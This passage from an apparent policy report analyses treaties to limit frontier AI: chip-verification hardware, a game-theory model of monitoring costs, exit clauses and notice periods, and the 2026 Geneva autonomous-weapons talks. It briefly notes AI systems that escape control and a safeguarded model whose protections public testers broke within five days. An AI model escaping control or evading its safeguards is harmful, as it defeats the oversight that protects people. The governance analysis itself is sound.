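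Both versions could reduce the risk of espionage, because the processor might show a foreign government only that the chip had complied, without revealing the model it was running. With blocking, the other side would also not need to detect a banned training run and respond in time, because the chip could not be used for one. This would work only for chips that had the processor, so inspectors would still have to look for chips without it.

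A device that can block forbidden work might also block permitted work. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a flaw deliberately built into such a device could let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. Chinese regulators, already wary of backdoors in the H20 chip, would have much more to fear from a device designed to control chips. American officials would presumably have the same fear about a device made in China.

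Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not do that, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only when the two agreed. Each could also build the protective cases for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to raise costs somewhat, for example from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

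The two sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that testers take apart one device in every thousand, chosen at random. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A state would let fewer foreigners into its data centres but would rely on foreigners to supervise its chip supply.

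A government that mainly fears spies should prefer verification hardware to inspectors, while one that fears losing control of its own economy may prefer inspectors, because it can expel them. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through chips. That would protect a state from abuse, but it could also give an accused state a veto, as in the MIRI draft.

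The hardware is also years away, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors at first. The parties could agree to replace some inspections with the devices as they became available, which might make the early intrusion easier to accept.

### How much monitoring would states buy?

Gan asks how much two rivals would pay to monitor each other, leaving espionage out. In the scenario, a leading country and a rival six months behind agree to pause frontier development for 36 months. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

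These payoffs come from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks away. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and racing subtracts 0.8. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

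Suppose that monitoring would reveal a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). If one does arrive, the rival resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), which means m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

With a response window of 12 months, monitoring must produce at least about 0.032 findings a month to deter cheating. At that rate, monitors would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. This is enough in the model because states already gain a lot from cooperating and a state caught cheating loses a lot.

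Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m. Before that cost, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At the start, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, which is still more than the 1 it would get from racing.

The agreement becomes harder to sustain because both countries keep adding chips to serve customers during the pause. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. The later a follower broke the agreement, the more chips it would have for its secret programme and the faster it would catch up with the leader, even if neither country's AI had improved in the meantime. The leader would then have less time to respond.

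| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.9 months and the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before development restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign, because they would pay for at most 0.028 findings a month and would need more than that on the first day.

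Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if either the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a finding or compute doubled every three months. Limiting the supply of new chips should slow the decline, but it would also restrict the ordinary AI services that a pause is meant to leave alone. Alternatively, the two countries could commit to equal safety research and verify that too. In Gan's example, this makes cooperation safer and extends it to month 25.5, still well short of Plan A's five-year pause.

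An agreement between near equals is harder to maintain. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two could not make an agreement, though they could start one if the cost fell by half. American export controls may therefore make a pause easier to police by limiting China's compute. But a weaker China may expect less from the agreement. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, cooperation ends at month 10.8 because the follower has less reason to comply.

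A nervous government might want far more monitoring than Gan's calculation requires. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% with a 12-month window would require ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is more than three times what the two countries would pay for. Gan's result is reassuring only if each government trusts the other to make roughly the same calculation.

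Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The model also counts a breakout as successful if the follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that did so would still reach the most advanced stage of AI later than the leader, so it would gain only if a temporary lead was useful in itself.

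The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. Coe and Vaynman argue that the budget for inspections is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. If that holds for AI, Gan's figure for monitoring is much too high and cooperation could last longer. But checks that idle or slow down expensive chips would cost more than inspectors' salaries.

Gan's price also excludes the security that countries lose through transparency. Suppose each country loses 0.3 in security by opening its data centres, whatever happens afterwards. Each would then pay for at most 1.2/27, or 0.044 findings a month, and cooperation would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss were greater than about 0.64, neither country would sign, even though the monitoring would work and both could afford it.

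## How do exit clauses affect willingness to join?

In Gan's example, two countries sign a pause that suits them both, but about a year and a half later it no longer does. A government that foresees this will want to know how it could leave before it signs. Its rival would have the same right to leave, though, and might use it first.

### Insurance and its price

In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. States join more readily, and accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when a treaty turns out badly. But easy exit also tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and a state that expects its partners to quit has less reason to invest in complying.

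Suppose a state is considering a treaty that would limit AI development for ten years. It sees a 70% chance that the limit will benefit it by 2 units a year, and a 30% chance that the limit will cost it 6 units a year, perhaps because a non-member catches up. It will find out which after one year. If it can't leave, the treaty is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4, so it stays out. If it can leave on a year's notice, it bears the cost for only two years, and the treaty is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 12 = 10.4, so it joins.

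Now suppose the rival has the same right and a 30% chance of using it after the first year. The treaty's value falls to about 7, because the good years may end early. The state might also be unprepared when the race restarts, and if it would lose more than about 34 as a result, it should stay out after all. Longer notice reduces this loss by giving the state time to prepare, and it weakens the insurance only slightly, since cutting the notice from twelve months to four would raise the 10.4 only to 11.6.

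Timothy Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state expecting to grow stronger gives up more by accepting terms that are hard to escape. Such a state will often demand a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit. If Chinese officials expect their chipmakers to catch up, they have a reason to want an easy way out of any deal that reflects today's American lead.

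States rarely use exit clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of those treaties had lost any members.

### Ways to end or loosen a commitment

| Provision | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The treaty ends on a set date | New START, ten years |
| Renewal | The parties agree to continue | New START, one extension of up to five years |
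| Withdrawal with notice | A state may leave for any reason after a waiting time | Paris Agreement, one year |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | A state must say what has endangered its supreme interests | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), three months |
| Relaxation condition | The limits loosen once the parties meet some test | A compute limit that rises when safety methods improve |

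Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if every party consents, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. The default notice period is then twelve months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that over half of the treaties in one sample set a different period.

A clause about extraordinary events is less strict than it sounds because, according to Helfer, the departing state generally decides for itself whether the events are serious enough. Having to give reasons may embarrass a government, but it won't stop one that is determined to leave.

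A fixed term can make a promise more credible. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) illustrates this with an agreement on coffee exports. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African growers expected to need bigger ones soon. The two sides could settle on quotas because the agreement would expire and they could bargain again. By 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%, but the cooperation had continued. Koremenos argues that each state found the terms worth keeping for a limited time, though it might not have kept them forever. A short-term AI agreement might likewise give states less reason to hold out for perfect terms.

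Koremenos's earlier work supports the general pattern. In a random sample of agreements, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that states use fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less often when fixed terms are burdensome. In her model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states have less reason to renegotiate when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they learn less from experience about who is gaining from it. This could easily happen with AI, where a new algorithm might change the balance more than the treaty did.

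The drawback of a fixed term is that the penalty for cheating shrinks as the end approaches. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, each year of the deal was worth 1.5 more to a state than a year of racing. If both states expect to race after the deal expires, a state whose cheating ends the deal five years early loses 7.5, ignoring discounting, while one whose cheating ends it six months early loses only 0.75. A good chance of renewal would increase the loss from cheating near the end.

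### When should the limits end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how earlier treaties end. It covers the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty once its aim has been achieved. Their exit provisions mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

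A ban on biological weapons is meant to be permanent, so it does little harm to leave out a way to decide when it should end. But many supporters of a compute limit want AI development to resume when it is safe, so they need some way to decide when that is.

Finke proposes four standards for a relaxation condition and ranks them. First, the condition should track the real danger accurately, even when companies try to game it. Second, it should leave states enough control over their own affairs. Third, everyone should be able to verify that the parties have met it. Fourth, it should preferably have worked in an earlier treaty.

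If a limit on AI development is set to end after five years, anyone can check whether the time has passed, but that isn't evidence that AI is safe. A period without serious AI accidents is better evidence, though still weak, because systems built under the limit may be safer than those built after it ends. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict. Technical tests look more objective, yet a system can pass one and still be unsafe. Finke describes a safeguarded model that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without getting it to answer every forbidden question in the test. When its developer invited the public to try, within five days several people found methods that worked on every question.

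Finke recommends agreeing on the limits first, because nobody yet knows which conditions for relaxing them would be good enough. The limits would last five years, during which a new international body would draft the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

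The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left cuts to a later protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops too fast for governments to study it before restraining it.

Leaving the conditions for lifting the limits until later would make an agreement between two powers easier to sign, but what happened to the limits by default would affect who had the advantage in the later talks. If the limits lapsed unless both powers agreed to extend them, the power less worried about AI could demand concessions for its consent. If they continued until both agreed to relax them, the power that gained more from keeping them would have the advantage, and the other might never sign.

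### Would four months be enough?

Finke derives the four months from a scenario in which a non-member that had been far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months, but developers have completed one large facility in about four.

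With a four-month notice period, a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the agreement just as the fastest outsider finished its data centre. If the member's intelligence services took two months to notice the site, it would be free two months after the data centre opened. With the same delay but twelve months of construction, it would be free six months before the opening. Four months is therefore short enough for a typical project but slightly too long for the fastest.

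The outsider might not need a new building. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, but acknowledges that smaller facilities could be quicker to build. The MIRI draft's limit is so much lower that a thousand H100s in an existing data centre could reach it in about twelve days. With a limit that low, even one month's notice might be too long.

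Members also need a long notice period to protect them from each other. If the United States left, its data centres would already exist, so China could learn little from construction times about how soon it had to respond. Four months would probably be enough for China to reassemble its research teams, but not to build another gigawatt-scale site. The United States might have less to fear from a Chinese departure, since even two years into Gan's pause the follower would need nearly six months to overtake it. Four months' warning would add usefully to that time if China kept to the limits and left inspectors in place until its last day as a member.

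Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that treaties tend to require longer notice of withdrawal when members are tempted to cheat. Finke notes that four months would be at only the 28th percentile of notice periods among the 86 agreements they analysed. An AI limit would strongly tempt members to cheat, which suggests a longer period than Finke's four months. The MIRI draft's twelve months would protect the remaining members better, but a government that saw an outsider catching up would probably break such a treaty rather than wait.

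A treaty could have two notice periods for withdrawal, perhaps twelve months normally and one or two months if inspectors confirmed that a non-member was close to overtaking the members. The shorter period would need a clear test, or every departing state would claim it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-member could realistically build frontier AI.

### How states have left

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, but talks with the United States persuaded it to suspend its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained and claimed to be free of the treaty the next day. Many members still don't accept this argument, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice period gave diplomats time in 1993 because North Korea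 was willing to bargain, but it gave them almost none in 2003.

In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush said the treaty stopped his government from protecting the country against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia objected but had no need to hurry, because the Americans would take years to build even a small defence and Russia had enough missiles to overwhelm it. The length of the notice therefore hardly mattered, but a few months could matter a great deal in AI.

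When the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019, it immediately suspended its obligations, and Russia did the same. The treaty formally ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The six months' notice did little to delay the missile because work on it could continue in the meantime. If an AI treaty also allowed preparation during the notice period, a departing state could have its chips, data and code ready on the day the treaty's limits ended.

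Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, in 2025. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. The convention requires six months' notice, and a state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The five states therefore had good reason to leave while at peace. Ukraine was already at war and announced that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text doesn't provide for that. An AI treaty that blocked withdrawal during a crisis might similarly encourage nervous members to leave before one began.

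New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either side having to give notice. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, and China refused.

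The US and Russian governments had known New START's final date for five years, but Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, could point only to a reported informal understanding not to do anything drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Five years' warning helped little when the two governments disagreed about which countries the next treaty should include. Finke's five-year agreement could end the same way if Washington or Beijing refused to renew it until another country joined.

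### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

A treaty amendment normally needs ratification, which in the United States could mean another two-thirds vote in the Senate. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a compute limit would be nine times too loose after a two-year ratification.

Governments have avoided this problem elsewhere by making a treaty's technical details easier to amend than the rest of it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its lists of chemicals without ratification, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, though adding a new chemical still requires ratification. No state has left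 the protocol, but its members have in practice made these changes by consensus, so its history doesn't show how a great power would react to losing a vote.

The United States and China would probably both insist on a veto over an AI limit, which the MIRI draft gives them. Either could then block a necessary change. The treaty could instead include a schedule that lowers the limit by a factor of three each year unless both powers agree otherwise. But if the true rate of improvement were a factor of two a year, the limit would be five times tighter than intended after four years, and if it were a factor of four, the limit would be about three times too loose. The powers could let a technical body correct the schedule within a fixed range and keep their vetoes over larger changes.

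New limits set under an AI agreement would also have to bind companies. In 2006 an American appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress might therefore have to authorise a regulator in advance to apply each new AI limit. Senators would be approving limits they had not seen, and might agree only if the United States could leave the agreement when it disliked them.

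## How does bargaining among a few AI powers differ from bargaining at the UN?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could change the limits for every member whenever they both agreed. That would be quick, but the other members would have no vote on rules that bound them. At the United Nations, nearly every country can take part, and in some talks any one of them can block a decision.

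### Who has leverage?

Very few states can train frontier AI or could soon. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. They had data on only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so these shares are rough.

China is close enough behind the United States in AI to undermine an American pause. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Either country could undermine a limit on AI development by refusing to join, so each has a veto in practice, whatever the treaty's voting rules.

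Other countries can use AI that they could not have trained. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. That gap is shorter than the one for Chinese models, partly because some of the open models were American. No treaty could recall a model that people had already downloaded. But training a better one still takes a lot of chips, and nearly everyone depends on a few suppliers for them.

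Taiwan and the Netherlands have leverage because of TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies lead in several of the chemicals used to make chips. These states could keep newcomers out and slow everyone's expansion, but they could do nothing about chips that the United States and China already have. The United States also limits their freedom to choose, because its export rules cover many foreign machines that contain American technology, and Taiwan relies on its help for defence.

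The Gulf states have money and electricity for data centres but import the chips. The European Union's main leverage is access to its market. Russia trains no frontier models, but it can block decisions in the Security Council and in any talks that work by consensus. Most other governments have a vote at the UN but almost no direct influence over AI development.

### Why fewer states should find it easier to agree

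In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 30 to a group of states. A state that receives half of the benefit (15) would pay for the project alone, but a state that receives a tenth (3) would not.

Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), gave further reasons why the number of states matters. With more states, it is harder to find terms that suit everyone, and it is more likely that at least one will cheat whatever the others do. There are also more relationships to manage. Two states have one relationship between them, ten have 45, and 128 have 8,128.

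Punishing a violator also becomes harder as more states join an agreement. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane pointed out in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that states must be able to identify a cheat, direct their retaliation at it, and have a reason to retaliate. If China broke a two-party AI agreement, the United States could resume training and harm only China. In an agreement with twenty members, resuming training would also harm eighteen states that had done nothing wrong. Axelrod and Keohane thought that international institutions could reduce this problem by setting common standards and sharing information about who had broken them.

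Two rivals can fail to agree where a larger group would succeed. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worries about a rival's gains hinder cooperation most when there are only two states. Suppose each state subtracts the average gain of all the others from its own, and a deal gives two states 2 each. If there are no other states, each has a net gain of zero and no reason to sign. If there are eight others that get nothing from the deal, the average gain of the others is only 2/9, so each signatory has a net gain of about 1.8. But the presence of other states would make an AI deal easier only if the United States and China cared about their position relative to those states, and at present they mostly compare themselves with each other.

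A small group may also have other priorities. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they issued a joint text on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives all four points, and none mentions AI.

### How many states would act together?

In his 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett studied how large an agreement can become when no authority can force states to join. He looked for a group of states that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

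Suppose there are ten identical states. Acting, for example by cutting pollution, costs a state 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone loses 1.5, so none does. The members of an agreement do whatever is best for them jointly. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by acting, so they do nothing. Three would each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they act.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
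|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0, because the other two stop |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3, because the other three continue |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9, because the other nine continue |

The agreement is stable only with three members. Each of the three stays because its departure would end the agreement. A fourth member would leave, because it would save 2.5 and lose only the benefit of 1 from its own action. The three members then produce a total benefit of 22.5 for all ten states, compared with 75 if everyone acted. With a hundred states, the stable number would still be three, and they would achieve only 3% of the possible gain. Barrett concluded that agreements of this kind tend to achieve little when cooperation would be most valuable.

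Members can change this result by giving each other something that outsiders cannot have. If membership also brings a benefit v, a state in any group of four or more prefers to stay when v exceeds 1.5, which is the cost of acting minus the state's own share of the resulting benefit. The MIRI draft offers members AI chips. This would work only if the states that supply chips also refused to sell them to outsiders, so a few of those states may matter more to an agreement than a hundred states without chip factories.

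### When one defector is enough

In Barrett's example, three states can do some good while the others do nothing. A limit on AI may be different, because a single state that builds an uncontrollable system could harm everyone, including the states that held back. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) calls such cases weakest-link problems. Smallpox was one, because it could spread again from the last country that had it.

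Suppose there are five AI-capable states. Each loses 2.5 by exercising restraint and gains 5 only if all five exercise it. If they all do, each has a net gain of 2.5. If one leaves, the other four no longer benefit from restraint, so they stop and everyone gets 0. No state can benefit from the others' restraint without exercising it too, so an agreement among all five is stable.

An outcome in which nobody holds back is also stable. A state should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to hold back, but if there are four partners who decide independently, each must be at least 84% likely to, and if there are nine, at least 93%. Adding members still makes agreement harder, but because of mistrust rather than free-riding.

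This version leaves out the possibility that a defector wins a lead. A state that could gain 4 by secretly breaking away would prefer that to the 2.5 it gets from restraint. If it gets 0 when caught in time, the others would need at least a 37.5% chance of catching it in time to deter it. In Barrett's original model, the remaining members see a departure and adjust at once, which would be too optimistic for AI.

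AI probably lies somewhere between the two cases. A state two years behind would not immediately undo a pause by the United States and China, so those two could gain useful time by acting alone. As other states caught up, the problem would become more like smallpox, and the agreement would need every state that could train a dangerous model. It would not need countries that had no way to get enough chips. Better algorithms would let more countries train such a model each year, so waiting would make the bargaining group larger.

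### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Governments have tried bargaining in a large group over one kind of AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human.

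Support for new rules was broad. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to A News, a Turkish news site. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW start negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). When the parties met in Geneva on 16 November, a clear majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to finish in one year.

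Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules on these weapons and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. At earlier meetings, all three had argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The United States and Russia also build such weapons and want to stay free to develop them. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, the United States suggested that any negotiations should last five years, while France sought a compromise combining binding and voluntary rules.

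Russia began by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The objection blocked the agenda on the first day and pushed much of the week's discussion into closed informal meetings. On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

The most detailed account of the drafting is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them. Others wanted to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The new text would mainly clarify or codify existing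 law and add rules only where necessary.

On Friday a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed sure how to interpret. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through the night. They replaced the protocol with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding elements, and at about two in the morning offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

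"Negotiate" would have committed the parties to bargaining over an agreed text, while "elaborate" leaves room for two more years of discussion. Under the final mandate, a group of government experts will develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. Since the group must also work by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028.

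It is hard to know how much of the result was due to Russia, because under a consensus rule, once one state has objected, others that dislike a proposal do not have to say so. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that a diplomat told AFP on the last night that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Løvold blames the Americans as well. But according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

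Antena 3 also lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may have given up little by taking this position. In earlier CCW papers, it narrowly defined the weapons it would ban as ones that humans could not switch off, and few armies would want such weapons anyway. The same article describes NATO countries as favouring a protocol, but lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the opponents of a binding one. Perhaps they would have accepted binding rules without preferring them.

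Consensus among so many states is fragile even without a determined opponent. If each of 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance of no objections would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. With only two states, each would need a 47% chance of objecting to produce the same result. Real objections are not independent, but the calculation shows why texts become weaker as delegates try to satisfy everyone.

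### Would talks on AI development go the same way?

The Geneva talks are weak evidence about a limit on AI development, because the subject and the opponents were different. Autonomous weapons are already useful to armies at war, and a government that gives them up may expect to lose soldiers or battles. Nobody in Geneva asked states to give up an AI that might destroy its owner, so the talks could not show whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes governments more flexible. A rule on weapons would also cover how armies use software in combat. Inspectors could hardly check that, but they can count the chips in a data centre.

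Russia was the main obstacle in Geneva, but an agreement to slow frontier AI could begin without it. The Geneva talks are still relevant because the United States was reluctant to accept binding rules even on a narrow class of AI. They also suggest that broad support does little to move a major power that has a veto, since the 163 states behind the General Assembly's call could not get the word "negotiate" into the report.

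Campaigners now want to move the weapons talks to a forum where no state has a veto, as the countries that banned landmines did in the 1990s. A ban on a weapon can do some good even if major powers stay out, but a limit on frontier AI without the United States or China would not cover most of the computers it was meant to control.

### Rival forums for AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence each year without recommending policies. The Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. Its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026.

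China supports the UN's role but has also proposed a separate body. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China would like to host in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries, and did not propose that it limit frontier AI.

The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. By mid-2026 the group had 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

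Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement and the text. The signatories "declare our common understanding" that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security, which is the wording of a political declaration. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including ones on supply chains and AI security. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that delegates at the signing discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

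| Forum | Who takes part | What it does | Does it limit frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Discusses how to govern civilian AI | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assesses evidence each year | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state that wants to join, under China's proposal | Would coordinate rules and share technology | Not in China's proposal |
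| San Francisco Declaration | The United States and nine partners | Protects AI supply chains | No |

Ten governments could agree on the San Francisco declaration partly because they already wanted roughly the same thing and excluded their main competitor. The declaration does not name China, but it refers to "hostile actors" who might steal or acquire sensitive technology (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). In a talk published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, presented it as part of winning the AI race.

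China objected immediately. Its foreign ministry opposed "exclusive groupings" in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of trying to blockade the supply chain.

In principle, such a coalition could help enforce a limit, because it includes many of the states that could refuse chips to outsiders. But the first ten signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). China would also have to believe that a group formed to help the United States win the race would restrain American companies too.

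### Speed and legitimacy

Meyer told reporters in Geneva that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". A limit on frontier AI first needs agreement from the countries with the power. Two governments could settle in a few months what 128 have not settled in ten years if both wanted to, but often they don't. Even the emergency mechanism for AI incidents that Bessent discussed with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in September was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

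Leaving everyone else out would eventually cause practical problems, because the two powers would need other countries to report chip imports, admit inspectors and refuse to host secret projects. Governments with no say in the rules might see them as a way for two rich countries to keep a technology to themselves, much as China sees Pax Silica. Some might then welcome a developer who wanted to escape the limit. The poorest countries could also reasonably object to losing medical or economic benefits because of a risk others created.

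These countries can have a voice without each having a veto. The UN can hold treaty conferences that decide by a two-thirds vote. An AI treaty could let all its members vote on how to share AI services while the United States and China kept their vetoes over the compute limit. Many states would still resent that inequality, but they might accept it in return for chips, access to models, or a fixed date for reviewing the two powers' privileges.

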